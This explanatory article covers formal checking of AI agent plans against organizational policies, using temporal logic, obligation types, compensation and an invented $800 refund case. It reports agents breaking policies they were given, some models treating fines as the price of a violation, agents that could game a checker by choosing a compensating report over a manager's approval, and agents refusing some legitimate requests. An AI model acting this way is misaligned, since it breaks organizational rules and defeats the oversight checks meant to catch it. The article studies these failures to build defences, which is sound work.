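# Formally checking AI agent plans against organizational policies before they execute

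## Agents, plans, policies and the moment of checking

Formal checking of agent plans uses logic and automated proof to establish, before an AI agent acts, whether its intended actions comply with the rules of the organization it works for. It combines two bodies of research. Computer scientists who study business processes have long written laws and company rules in formal languages and compared workflows with them. Research on AI agents that issue refunds, change bookings and edit records for organizations is much newer. Whether the older methods work for these agents depends on what an agent's plan consists of and when the check takes place.

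### Agents, tool calls and plans

A language model produces text, and it becomes an agent when software around it turns some of that text into actions. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each a function with a name and typed arguments, such as one that cancels a reservation given its number. A tool call is model output that names a tool and fills in its arguments. As OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains, the model passes this call as data to the developer's application, whose code then reads the records or takes the action. The application returns the result, and the model either makes another call or answers the user. Before the application executes a call, ordinary software can hold it, inspect it and refuse to run it.

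A plan is the set of tool calls an agent intends to make, with their order and the conditions for each branch, fixed before any of them runs. Definitions vary a little. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, treats a plan as a finite sequence of actions. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) allows a plan to branch on the results of earlier calls. Branching suits customer service better because the right next step usually depends on what a look-up returns.

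A trace is the sequence of steps in one possible execution of a plan, together with the states they produce. A plan with branches has several traces. He and colleagues give a plan for cancelling an airline reservation that looks up the booking, computes the hours since the customer made it, and then either cancels (24 hours or less) or declines (more than 24). This plan has two traces. It is faulty because it never checks whether the customer has already flown any of the flights, which the airline's rules require the agent to do before cancelling. Testing the plan on a three-day-old booking would not reveal the fault, because the plan would correctly decline and the missing check matters only on the trace that cancels.

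Many agents have no plan in this sense. They choose each call after reading the result of the last one, so not even the agent itself could write down the whole course of action in advance. There is no whole plan to check until the developer makes the agent commit to one.

### Why a policy in the prompt guarantees nothing

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something under stated conditions. An organization's policy is the set of norms it applies to its own work, including the laws that bind it. Violating a norm means failing to do what an obligation in force requires, or doing what a prohibition in force forbids.

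The usual way to give an agent a policy is to paste the document into its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user message. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this arrangement, in which an agent with database tools and a written policy serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The tools' code also enforces some of the rules. For example, a tool returns an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method missing from the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the written policy. The baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Compliance with such rules depends entirely on the model reading the policy correctly and acting on it every time.

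Agents often do not follow the policies they are given. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran a small open-weight model of 26 billion parameters on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and compared its behaviour with a hand-encoded version of the policy. Of 353 calls that changed the database, 234 (66.3%) broke at least one encoded clause. The share drops to 36.8% if the clause on customer confirmation is read more permissively, to accept confirmation for a batch of actions. The result depends heavily on how a person formalizes that clause, but the share is high on either reading.

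Stronger models do better. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 with requests written to induce a violation. In every violating case, the agent was allowed to use the tool but used it in a prohibited way, such as making a transfer above a set limit. Without the policy, the agent executed a violating call in over 98% of these episodes, which is unsurprising because the researchers built the test from calls that an agent proposed without knowing the policy. With the policy in the prompt, it did so in 13% to 15%. It also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. These requests were designed to cause trouble, so the rate is probably lower in ordinary use, but some users of a public deployment will write such requests.

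Consistency is a separate difficulty. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, which measures the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports a mean pass^4 of 0.42 for a GPT 5.4 agent across airline, retail and telecom tasks, and traces compliance failures to both forbidden actions and omitted steps, such as identifying the customer. The score is an imperfect measure of compliance because it does not separate rule-breaking from incompetence and mainly compares the final state of the database. An agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm can therefore break the policy and still pass.

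Reading the policy better would not prevent every violation, either. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look proper given everything the agent can see, but break a rule because of a fact missing from its context, such as an attribute of a customer record or an event earlier in the session. A formal checker has the same limitation unless someone supplies the missing fact.

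*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" prompts and recommends them for guiding a model but not for enforcing a precisely defined rule. Even a measured error rate close to zero is not enough for enforcement, because it describes only the requests that the testers tried and does not exclude a violation on the next one. A proof over all traces of a plan would exclude violations, provided that the formal rules and the tool descriptions are correct and the agent follows the plan.

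### Business processes and compliance by design

Organizations faced the same question about their own procedures before they had agents. A business process model describes the activities that achieve a business goal and the order in which they may happen. Its basic elements are tasks and connectors. A sequence puts one task after another, an exclusive choice (xor) sends the process down exactly one of several branches, and a parallel split (and) starts several branches whose tasks may interleave. The de facto standard for drawing these models is BPMN, a flowchart notation defined in the Object Management Group's *Business Process Model and Notation* (2014).

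Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, uses a model with five tasks. Task A comes first. An exclusive choice follows: either C runs and the process ends, or B runs and then D and E run in parallel. To make it concrete, let A be receiving a return request, C rejecting it, B accepting it, D restocking the item and E notifying the customer. The model has three traces:

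- ⟨A, C⟩
- ⟨A, B, D, E⟩
- ⟨A, B, E, D⟩

Norms concern the effects of tasks as well as their order, so checking compliance requires information about both. Analysts annotate each task with its effects, written as logical formulas, and a function *State* gives the formulas that hold after each step of a trace. If *t* is the trace ⟨A, B, D, E⟩ and *State*(*t*, 3) = {p, q, r}, then p, q and r hold once D, the third task, has finished. Two traces can contain the same tasks and end in the same state but pass through different states in between. In the example, the customer hears of the decision before the item is back in stock on one trace and after it on the other, so one trace would comply with a norm requiring a particular order and the other would violate it.

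Agent plans correspond closely to business processes. A tool call corresponds to a task, an if-else on a returned value corresponds to an exclusive choice, and a description of what the tool does to the database corresponds to an annotation. Regorous is a compliance checker built on this approach. In *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology*, Governatori remarks that the method needs only a sequence of annotated events, so it could be used for many kinds of system besides business processes.

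How an organization uses such a model depends on its compliance strategy. Detective compliance looks for violations after the fact, through manual audits or automated reports based on checks hard-coded into the company's systems. Corrective compliance limits the consequences once a problem exists, for example when a new law makes an established procedure unlawful or a regulator begins to scrutinize the firm. Preventive compliance tries to stop violations before they happen. Governatori argues that relying on the detective and corrective strategies is unsustainable because laws change, companies keep revising their procedures, and hard-coded checks soon become too numerous to maintain.

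Compliance by design, the preventive method that Shazia Sadiq and Governatori proposed, moves compliance checking to the design stage. Analysts annotate the process model, write the regulation as formal rules, and compare the two before the organization puts the process into use. Fixing a fault at this stage only requires changing the process model.

The usefulness of the comparison once the process runs depends on who or what carries it out. If a workflow engine, a program that runs tasks in the order the model prescribes, executes the model faithfully, every run is compliant and later monitoring may become unnecessary. If people carry out the process and have latitude over what they do and when, the verified model is only a guide. An agent built on a language model is software, but in this respect it is more like those people than a workflow engine. He et al. point out that an agent may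 depart from its own verified plan because its outputs are partly random. They let the developer choose between a mode in which the plan only guides the agent and a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan. The strict mode makes the agent much more like a workflow engine.

### Before the first call, before each call, or afterwards

An agent can be checked at three moments, and Dantas and colleagues sort the research on agents by them. These moments correspond fairly closely to design time, run time and auditing, the division that *Are We Done with Business Process Compliance*, by Hashmi, Governatori and colleagues, found in 79 papers on business processes.

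The earliest time to check a plan is before the first tool call, when the whole plan is available. Nothing irreversible has happened yet, so the agent can revise a faulty plan without affecting the customer. The check can also detect when a required later step is missing. However, it needs a complete plan and has to reason about values that are not yet known, such as the age of the booking or whether the payment will go through. Of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, 15 check plans at this point, most of them on finite workflows specified in advance.

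A monitor can also check each call just before it runs. By then the call's arguments and the results of all earlier calls are known, and the agent need not have written a plan. But the monitor cannot check calls that the agent has not yet proposed. Suppose an agent that is moving a customer to another flight books the new one first and then tries to cancel the old one, which the rules forbid. The monitor correctly blocks the cancellation, but the customer now holds two bookings. He et al.'s main argument for checking the plan first is that a block late in the task can leave the agent with no compliant way to reach the goal.

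Hashmi and colleagues count run-time checking among the after-the-fact methods. The run-time tools they describe produce reports while a process is under way, and a person then has to correct the problem. An agent's application can withhold a call before it executes, so run-time checking can be preventive for agents.

The last moment to check is after the task, when an auditor or a program goes through the log. By then everything is known, including how the tools behaved, but it is too late to prevent a violation. Business process audits of this kind have relied on consultants reading logs by hand, which is slow and expensive. Governatori's method can automate the work by replaying each logged case through the procedure that checks a model at design time. The same formal rules can therefore be used at all three moments. At design time the checker runs through every trace with abstract data,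 at run time it follows one case with real data up to the current step, and in an audit it follows that case to the end.

### An invented example: a refund policy

The following retailer, its policy and its agent are invented. The policy has five norms:

- **R1** forbids refunds more than 30 days after delivery.
- **R2** permits refunds for recalled products at any time, and R2 overrides R1.
- **R3** requires a manager's approval before any refund above $500.
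- **R4** requires a report to the finance department within two working days of any breach of R3.
- **R5** forbids refunds to accounts flagged for fraud. The retailer has stated no priority between R5 and R2.

A customer asks for a refund on a recalled product that cost $800 and arrived 45 days ago. The agent's plan is to look up the order, refund the $800 and email the customer.

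## Kinds of obligation and what it means to comply

The retailer's agent plans to refund $800 without asking a manager, which breaks R3. A program can detect this only if someone has defined when a norm applies to a plan, what fulfils it and what follows if the plan breaks it. Governatori defines these for business processes, and Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn later developed the definitions into a general framework in *Normative Requirements for Regulatory Compliance*.

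### What holds and what is required

The definitions compare two functions, *State* and *Force*. *State*(*t*, *n*) gives the formulas that hold after step *n* of trace *t*, and *Force*(*t*, *n*) gives the formulas that some obligation requires at that step. If "approved" is in *Force*(*t*, 2) but not in *State*(*t*, 2), it is required at step 2 but does not hold. Whether that is already a violation depends on the kind of obligation.

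In *Algorithms for Basic Compliance Problems*, Colombo Tosatto, El Kharbili and colleagues define a task as updating the current state by removing whatever contradicts the task's effects and then adding those effects. If a and b hold and a task has the effect not-a, the new state is {not-a, b}. A state may be incomplete, containing neither a formula nor its negation.

When an agent's state is incomplete, a missing fact can count for or against its plan. If an obligation requires a manager's approval and the state does not contain one, the plan fails. But R5 comes into force only if the state contains a fraud flag, so a plan that never reads the flag passes. The retailer could prevent this by adding a norm that requires the agent to check the flag before any refund.

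Governatori treats a prohibition of A as an obligation of not-A, so one set of definitions covers both. Nobody can violate a permission, so permissions such as R2 affect compliance only indirectly, by showing that no contrary obligation or prohibition holds or by triggering other norms. Obligations differ from ordinary program constraints because a process can violate an obligation and continue, so the formal account has to describe what happens after a violation as well as how to avoid one.

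### Punctual, achievement, maintenance and perdurant obligations

A punctual obligation is in force at a single step, and a trace violates it if the required formula is missing from the state at that step. Governatori's example comes from Australia's 2012 telecommunications consumer protection code, which requires a supplier to immediately acknowledge a complaint made in person or by telephone.

Other obligations stay in force over an interval, from step *n* to step *m*. For an achievement obligation, the required formula must hold at least once. For example, the same code gives suppliers two working days to acknowledge a complaint that arrives by email. Nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it, so this obligation is non-preemptive, meaning that only steps within the interval count. A trace violates it if the formula is absent from *State*(*t*, *k*) for every *k* from *n* to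 *m*.

A preemptive obligation can also be fulfilled before it comes into force, so a trace violates it only if the formula is absent from every state up to step *m*. For example, under Australia's Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006, a person may submit the required report for certain movements of physical currency at any time before the movement takes place.

A maintenance obligation requires its formula to hold at every step of the interval, so one failure violates it. Many prohibitions take this form. For example, under the telecommunications code, a supplier must not take credit management action over a disputed amount while it knows that the customer's complaint is unresolved. Under a literal reading of the definition, such a prohibition is violated unless the state explicitly includes the fact that no credit action has occurred, so an analyst has to record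 that fact at the outset.

A perdurant obligation remains in force after it is violated. A supplier that misses the two-day deadline has violated the code but must still acknowledge the complaint. Formally, the obligation is in force from *n* to *m*, and a trace violates it if the formula is absent from every state up to some step *k* between them. The norm's deadline determines *k*. If the norm also imposes a penalty for lateness, the supplier owes both the penalty and the acknowledgement.

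These distinctions are missing from much of the software that companies now use to control agents. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) examines Rego and Cedar, two policy languages used to permit or deny actions. Neither has a built-in way to express a duty that follows from a permitted action, such as logging access to a regulated dataset within 60 seconds. A policy author has to write a separate rule that checks for the log entry and connect it to the permission by hand. The paper's prototype attaches the duty to the permission, registers a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

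The omission is serious if ordinary regulations resemble the complaints section of the telecommunications code. Governatori's formalization of that section contains 90 distinct achievement obligations, compared with 11 maintenance and 5 punctual obligations. An allow-or-deny check on a single call handles a prohibition well, but it cannot establish that an agent will do something later.

### Compensation

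A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only because someone has violated another norm. Such obligations are common in legislation. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds several in the EU's AI Act, including duties to take corrective action after a breach. Some involve two parties. For example, if a notified body (an organization that assesses AI systems for conformity) fails in its duties, the authority that designated it must respond.

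Compensation is the case in which fulfilling the later obligation makes amends for the violation. Governatori uses a function *Comp* that assigns to each obligation *o* the set of obligations that compensate for breaking it. An obligation is compensable in a trace if this set is not empty and every member of it comes into force at some point. A trace compensates for a violation of *o* if, for every obligation *o′* in *Comp*(*o*), one of two conditions holds:

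- the trace does not violate *o′*, or
- the trace violates *o′* but compensates for that violation.

The second condition makes the definition recursive. If the retailer required an internal audit whenever a report to finance was late, a late report followed by an audit would still compensate for the original unapproved refund. An organization that finds this too lenient can delete the second condition, so that only a compensation fulfilled at the first attempt counts.

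In the formal rules, a chain of obligations joined by the symbol ⊗ expresses the same idea. In one of Governatori's examples, a restaurant with an alcohol licence must display it, and must pay a fine if it does not, which is written *show_licence* ⊗ *pay_fine*. A restaurant that pays the fine has compensated for violating the first obligation, whereas under a plain "or" it would not have violated anything. The fine is also non-preemptive, so the restaurant cannot pay it in advance for the right to hide its licence.

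Compensation has two different uses in the documents Governatori cites. It can provide a second-best outcome, as when the telecommunications code requires suppliers to resolve complaints fairly and efficiently and to escalate them internally if the customer asks. It can also impose a sanction, as in a software foundation's deed that requires contributors who breach their warranties to indemnify the foundation.

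A logic needs at least three grades of outcome to represent violations that can be compensated for. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that standard deontic logic defines the obligatory as whatever is true in every ideal world, and that a world with a violation is not ideal even if someone has compensated for it. But that world is still better than one with the violation and no compensation.

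### Full, partial and weak compliance

A trace complies with a policy if it violates none of the policy's norms. A process or plan may have many traces. Governatori calls it fully compliant if every trace complies and partially compliant if at least one does. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues add that it is non-compliant if no trace complies.

Suppose the retailer's agent used its three-step plan for every refund request. The plan would be partially compliant with R3, because traces for orders of $500 or less comply and traces for orders over $500 do not. The order record, not the agent, determines which trace occurs, so partial compliance does not justify running the plan. It does help with repair, because it shows that the agent can keep part of the plan and change the rest.

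A trace is weakly compliant if it compensates for every violation it contains. Governatori's paper defines the term this way, but its description of the Regorous checker calls a process "weakly compliant" if at least one trace complies, which is partial compliance. Neither property implies the other. A plan with one trace that has no violations and another that has an uncompensated violation is only partially compliant, while a plan that violates a rule and compensates for it on every trace is only weakly compliant.

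### The refund plan, step by step

We can apply the definitions to the $800 refund, assuming that the account has no fraud flag and that the recall permits the refund despite the 30-day limit. The remaining rules are R3, the approval rule, and R4, the duty to report a breach of R3 within two working days.

R3 is a preemptive achievement obligation. It comes into force when the look-up shows that the requested refund is $800, and its deadline is the refund. A manager's approval from before the look-up would count. R4 is a non-preemptive achievement obligation, because nobody can report a breach before it occurs. The table follows the original three-step plan and adds a report as a fourth step.

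| Step | Added to the state | Required at this step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | price $800, product recalled | approval | approval still outstanding |
| 2. Refund $800 | refund made | approval | R3 violated |
| 3. Email the customer | customer informed | report to finance | report still outstanding |
| 4. Report to finance | finance informed | report to finance | R4 fulfilled |

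The deadline for approval arrives at step 2, but "approved" is in neither *State*(*t*, 1) nor *State*(*t*, 2). The refund call cannot grant approval, so the trace violates R3. This violation brings R4 into force.

The original plan ends after step 3, probably seconds after the refund. Almost all of the two working days remain, so the report is still pending and R4 is not yet violated. Governatori's definitions count steps, not hours, so whoever builds the checker must decide how to treat a deadline that falls after the plan ends. The safer convention treats the last step as the deadline, because no later step in the plan will send the report. Under that convention, the three-step plan violates both R3 and R4 and compensates for neither.

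The four-step plan fulfils R4. If the report compensates for the missing approval, the plan is weakly compliant. But *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) allows for norms that have the form of a compensation although the required response does not legally compensate for the breach, and R4 could well be one of them. The finance department learns from the report what happened, but the report neither recovers the $800 nor lets a manager make the decision that R3 reserves for managers. The retailer has to state which reading it intends, because the person who formalizes the policy should not decide this through the choice of symbol.

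The retailer might also intend R3 to be perdurant, so that a manager must still review the refund afterwards. The agent would then need retrospective approval as well as the report.

A fully compliant plan is easy to find. After the look-up, the agent asks a manager, refunds the money if the manager approves, and otherwise tells the customer that it cannot give a refund. Both traces satisfy R3, and R4 never comes into force.

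### Plans that set out to break a rule

If R4 counts as compensation, the four-step plan would pass Regorous's standard test, under which a process is compliant when every trace fulfils its obligations or compensates for the violations. This is sensible for a company's own procedures, because staff miss deadlines and a good process model covers both what may go wrong and what staff must do next.

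In the agent's plan, the violation is intentional. The definition of weak compliance doesn't capture this difference because it covers only the steps and states of a trace. An agent can easily exploit this gap, even without bad intent. Suppose the checker rejects the three-step plan and the agent revises it until the checker accepts. Waiting for a manager may take hours, while a report to finance takes one more call. An agent instructed to serve customers quickly would have good reason to choose the report every time, and in practice R3 would no longer require approval, only a report.

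Legal theorists have long argued over these two attitudes to rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contrasts Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about the material consequences of breaking the law, with H. L. A. Hart's "internal point of view", from which people use rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct. A checker that accepts weakly compliant plans applies a standard no higher than the bad man's.

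Experiments suggest that some models treat a penalty as a price. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve language models to recommend a supplier under a regulation that required environmentally certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated the requirement firmly and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the model complied in 34% of runs. When the fine was large and an audit was likely, it complied in every run. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

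Under the same small fine, Gemma 4 31B's compliance fell from 100% to 48%, but five of the twelve models still complied every time. The individual percentages are rough because each condition had only about 25 runs. The prompt also told the agents to be cost-conscious, and a fine that the company may never have to pay differs from compensation that the plan itself carries out. If anything, such compensation seems more tempting, because the agent can present the breach as already settled. Across the whole study, the agents' stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of violations, so simple oversight does not explain most of them.

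*Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, is a closer parallel to R3 because it fines agents that trade without required approvals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 incurred no penalized violations, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. It is unclear from these figures whether MiniMax M2.5 judged the fines worth paying or merely failed to obtain approvals. But strong models can run a business without breaking such rules, so a checker that requires full compliance need not make an agent useless.

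Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, compared the two attitudes by building them into a planner. A simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a grid. The cube was normally forbidden from entering the centre cell, and if it did enter, there was a compensatory duty to leave. One version of the planner discarded any action that it predicted would break the law. Another added a fixed penalty to a plan's score for each violation and chose the plan with the lowest total score. The first version kept the cube out of the centre in 65.5% of 400 runs and reached the goal in 66.2%. The second version kept it out in 44.8% but reached the goal in 95.8%.

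Some of these violations were accidental, because the planner often misjudged where the cube would land. With perfect information about the cube's position, the law-abiding version complied in 93% of runs. But both versions relied on the same imperfect perception, so much of the gap between them probably comes from the decision to assign penalties to violations.

In a second experiment from the same study, the researchers changed the rules during the run. In 152 of 400 runs, this left the cube in the centre cell against the rules, usually because a permission had just lapsed. In 114 of those cases, the robot followed the compensatory duty and moved the cube out by the next step. In most of them the robot had entered lawfully, and a planner with no rule for this situation would have had no guidance on how to recover.

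A checker should therefore reject a plan if the agent could avoid the violation by planning differently, however generous the compensation. If the violation depends on something outside the agent's control, such as a failed tool call or a rule that changes midway, the plan should include the compensation, and the checker should require only weak compliance for that trace. To apply this rule, the checker needs a plan description that marks which branches depend on the agent's choices and which depend on the environment. Governatori's traces do not contain this information.

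An absolute ban on chosen violations would sometimes be too strict, because preventing a greater harm may require one. A person should then make the decision. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that someone may require a machine to violate a norm only if they understand that the violation will occur and assume liability for it. A customer asking for a refund cannot assume the retailer's liability, so the request must go to an employee with the authority to accept the breach. For R3, that employee is probably the manager whose approval the rule requires, so asking for permission to break the rule would take as long as complying with it.

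The retailer can also choose when to tell the agent about the compensation. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving penalty figures out of the prompts of models that treat fines as costs. The agent still needs R4 after a breach, and the retailer could supply it then by following the prototype by Joshi and colleagues, which delivers a follow-up duty together with the result of the call that triggered it. The checker would hold R3 and R4 from the start, but the agent would receive R4 only after an unapproved refund had gone through. Such a refund could happen without any plan to break the rule, for instance if the order record showed a price of $480 and a later correction raised it to $520.

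## Whether temporal logic can express permissions and violations

A checker can test a plan against R3 and R4 only if someone has written both rules in a formal language. The most common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. LTL describes sequences of states like the one a trace produces. Researchers disagree about whether it can also describe what an organization permits and what should follow a violation.

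### Rules about order

An LTL formula combines facts such as "approved" with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→), and with operators that refer to later steps of the trace:

- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that.
- φ W ψ ("weak until"): the same, except that ψ may never hold, in which case φ must hold throughout.

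G and F can be defined in terms of each other, because "always φ" means the same as "never not-φ", or ¬F¬φ. Much of the dispute over permissions depends on this equivalence.

Pnueli's logic evaluates formulas on runs that never end, which suits an operating system, but a refund plan has a last step. In the finite-trace version, LTLf, F φ is false if φ has not become true by the last step. Dantas and colleagues use this version to define what it means for an agent's plan to satisfy a safety rule.

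R3, which requires a manager's approval before any refund above $500, becomes:

¬large_refund W approved

The formula is false for the three-step plan, because the refund at step 2 comes before any approval. It is true on both traces of a plan that asks the manager first, since the approval precedes the refund on one trace, and the manager declines and there is no refund on the other. With U in place of W, the formula would wrongly be false on the second trace, because U requires the approval to arrive eventually.

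Without the two-day limit, R4 becomes G(breach → F report). The three-step plan violates it under LTLf because the trace ends without a report. This matches the convention of treating the last step as the deadline. A monitor cannot detect the violation from the first two steps alone, because the report may still come. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against temporal formulas, postpones checking such rules until the trace is complete.

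The formula for R3 uses the fact "large_refund", so it depends on another program to compare the refund with $500. It also doesn't specify which order the manager must approve. If the agent handles several orders in one session, approval for a $600 coat permanently satisfies the formula, and the agent can then refund an $800 television without asking. Adding a quantifier fixes this by requiring that, for every order x, no large refund of x occurs until someone approves x. AgentLTL supports such quantifiers by collecting the relevant values from the recorded trace, substituting each one into the formula and checking the results separately. Before execution the values may still be unknown, so a plan checker has to reason about an arbitrary order instead.

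Procedures contain many rules about order, which temporal logic can express briefly. Elkoussy and Perez write the rule that a citation must follow every search as G(search → F cite). *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives developers a small language with words such as Before and After. Its system can reject a tool call because the agent has not yet called the authentication tool.

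Temporal logic is also attractive because its software is mature. A model checker takes a description of a system's states and transitions, together with a formula, and determines whether every run satisfies the formula. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis won the 2007 Turing Award for developing this technique, which the hardware and software industries had widely adopted. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (López and Hildebrandt, 2024) reviewed 46 studies from the period up to 2017 and found that model checking was the de facto technique. It found no comparable agreement on a language for the rules. LTL was the most popular, but only seven studies used it. Five studies used Formal Contract Logic and five used Process Compliance Language, both of which have operators for obligations.

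### The Privacy Act paradox

Governatori's case against LTL, in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, rests on two features of legislation: compensation for violations, and norms that depend on what other norms permit. To combine them, Governatori invents a Privacy Act modelled on Australian legislation of 2012:

- Section 1 forbids collecting personal information without a court order.
- Section 2 excuses an illegal collection if the collector destroys the information before accessing it.
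- Section 3 forbids collecting medical information, unless the collector has permission to collect personal information.

Under the Act's definitions, no information is both personal and medical.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the breach of section 1. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so section 3 forbade it to collect medical information, and nothing excuses that breach. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them considered it illegal to collect the medical information.

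To translate the policy into temporal logic, let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. A prohibition is usually a maintenance obligation, so a ban on A becomes G¬A, "A never happens". Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, typically defines a permission as the absence of a contrary obligation. The negation of G¬A is FA, so "A is permitted" becomes "A happens at some point".

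A court order that permits A is an exception to the ban on A. The ban G¬A and the permission FA would contradict each other, so Governatori makes the absence of a court order a condition of the ban. The formula "G¬A and A" cannot represent a violation, because no trace can satisfy it. Governatori therefore defines the compensation symbol ⊗ temporally, so that ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens at the same step or later.

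The table shows how the four resulting formulas evaluate on the company's trace, in which C is never true, A and D happen at step 1, and B happens at step 2.

| Formula | Intended meaning | Value on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it | True, because B follows A |
| N2: C → FA | A court order permits collecting personal information | True, because there is no court order |
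| N3: G¬A → G¬D | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | True, because A happens and G¬A is therefore false |
| N4: FA → FD | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | True, because A and D both happen |

All four formulas are true, so a checker would accept a trace that the lawyers considered illegal. The error is in N3, whose condition should be that the law forbids collecting personal information. Instead, the condition is G¬A, which means that nobody ever collects any. The company makes this condition false by breaking the first ban, so the second ban does not apply.

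Governatori traces the problem to a definition of permission that is not specific to LTL. If an act is permitted whenever it occurs in at least one legal state, and a compensated violation counts as somehow legal, then the violation is permitted too. The paper reports that the paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, and conjectures that a similar one arises in other logics that define permission this way.

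The formulas also reject conduct that they should accept. Together, N3 and N4 make FA and FD equivalent, so a trace passes only if the company collects both kinds of information or neither. Governatori mentions this equivalence in a footnote about an earlier version and calls it harmless for the paper's purpose. But if a company illegally collects only personal information and then destroys it, N4 rejects the trace even though it is weakly compliant under the Act. The company could satisfy N4 by illegally collecting medical information as well. N2 also rejects a trace in which a company obtains a court order and then collects nothing.

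### A faulty translation or a limit of the logic

These errors come from translating "permitted" as "happens at some point", and the paper concedes that it refutes only this formalization. It argues that the translation is the natural one if a permission is the absence of a prohibition, and that LTL has no other way to represent permissions. It also considers building formulas from traces already known to be legal, but dismisses this as useless because a person would have to do the legal reasoning first, and the check could then only confirm the result.

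Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied with formulas that classify traces directly. In slightly simplified form they are:

- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB)))

Every trace satisfies exactly one of the three. The company's trace contains a step where D holds and C does not, so it is violating, as the lawyers said.

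This reply refutes the claim that LTL cannot sort the traces correctly. Governatori's complaint about useless checks does not apply to it either, because the three formulas come from the text of the Act and a new plan could fail them. But the formulas no longer represent permission. Section 3 refers to permission to collect personal information, and Alechina and colleagues replace it with C, since only a court order gives that permission. If parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent, somebody would have to find every formula that relies on C and change it to "court order or consent". In a logic with permissions, adding one rule would be enough, and its effect on section 3 would follow automatically.

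The retailer's policy shows a second cost. Translating R2, the permission for recalled products, in Governatori's way would force the retailer to refund every one of them, whether or not the customer asked. The better method is to write R2 into R1, the 30-day limit, as a condition:

G((late ∧ ¬recalled) → ¬refund)

R5, the ban on refunds to accounts flagged for fraud, becomes G(flagged → ¬refund). Suppose a customer with a fraud flag returns a recalled product. R2 permits the refund, R5 forbids it, and the retailer has not stated which rule takes priority. The two formulas forbid the refund. Because R2 is encoded only as an exception to R1, the checker cannot report a conflict between R2 and R5. Whoever wrote the formulas has given R5 priority, perhaps without noticing.

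*No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) had already made the same kind of argument against process checkers based on temporal logic. A later talk abstract, ACSW's *Professor Guido Governatori*, still claims that temporal logic either misses aspects of normative reasoning or produces legally wrong results. That claim is too strong, given the reply by Alechina and colleagues. López and Hildebrandt's summary of the objection is easier to defend: LTL has no basic notions of obligation, prohibition and permission, so modelling norms in it is awkward and the obvious formulas can be wrong.

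### Temporal logics with obligations and violations built in

One remedy is to keep the temporal operators and add to them, most simply with a fact that means "a violation has occurred". *Governing Governance* (2017) describes a logic by Jan Broersen and colleagues in which this fact becomes true if a deadline arrives before the required result. In an article in Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan define violations in a similar way, using LTL with operators for the past. Like R3, each norm has a triggering condition, a required result and a deadline. A state violates the norm if the deadline has arrived and the result has been missing ever since the trigger. This depends only on the trace up to that state, so later events cannot change the verdict.

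This handles deadlines that are events, but a plain violation fact does not record which violation a later repair belongs to. The formulas for the Privacy Act have the same weakness. If a company illegally collects two sets of personal information and then destroys one, that single destruction (B) satisfies FB for both collections. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) records the time of each violation and has separate operators for violated, repaired and punished norms. The logic can then match each repair to its own violation, even when one agent breaks the same norm several times. The retailer would need this if an agent made two unapproved refunds and reported only one. This requires variables for times and a known history, and the paper deals with simulations, where the history is certain.

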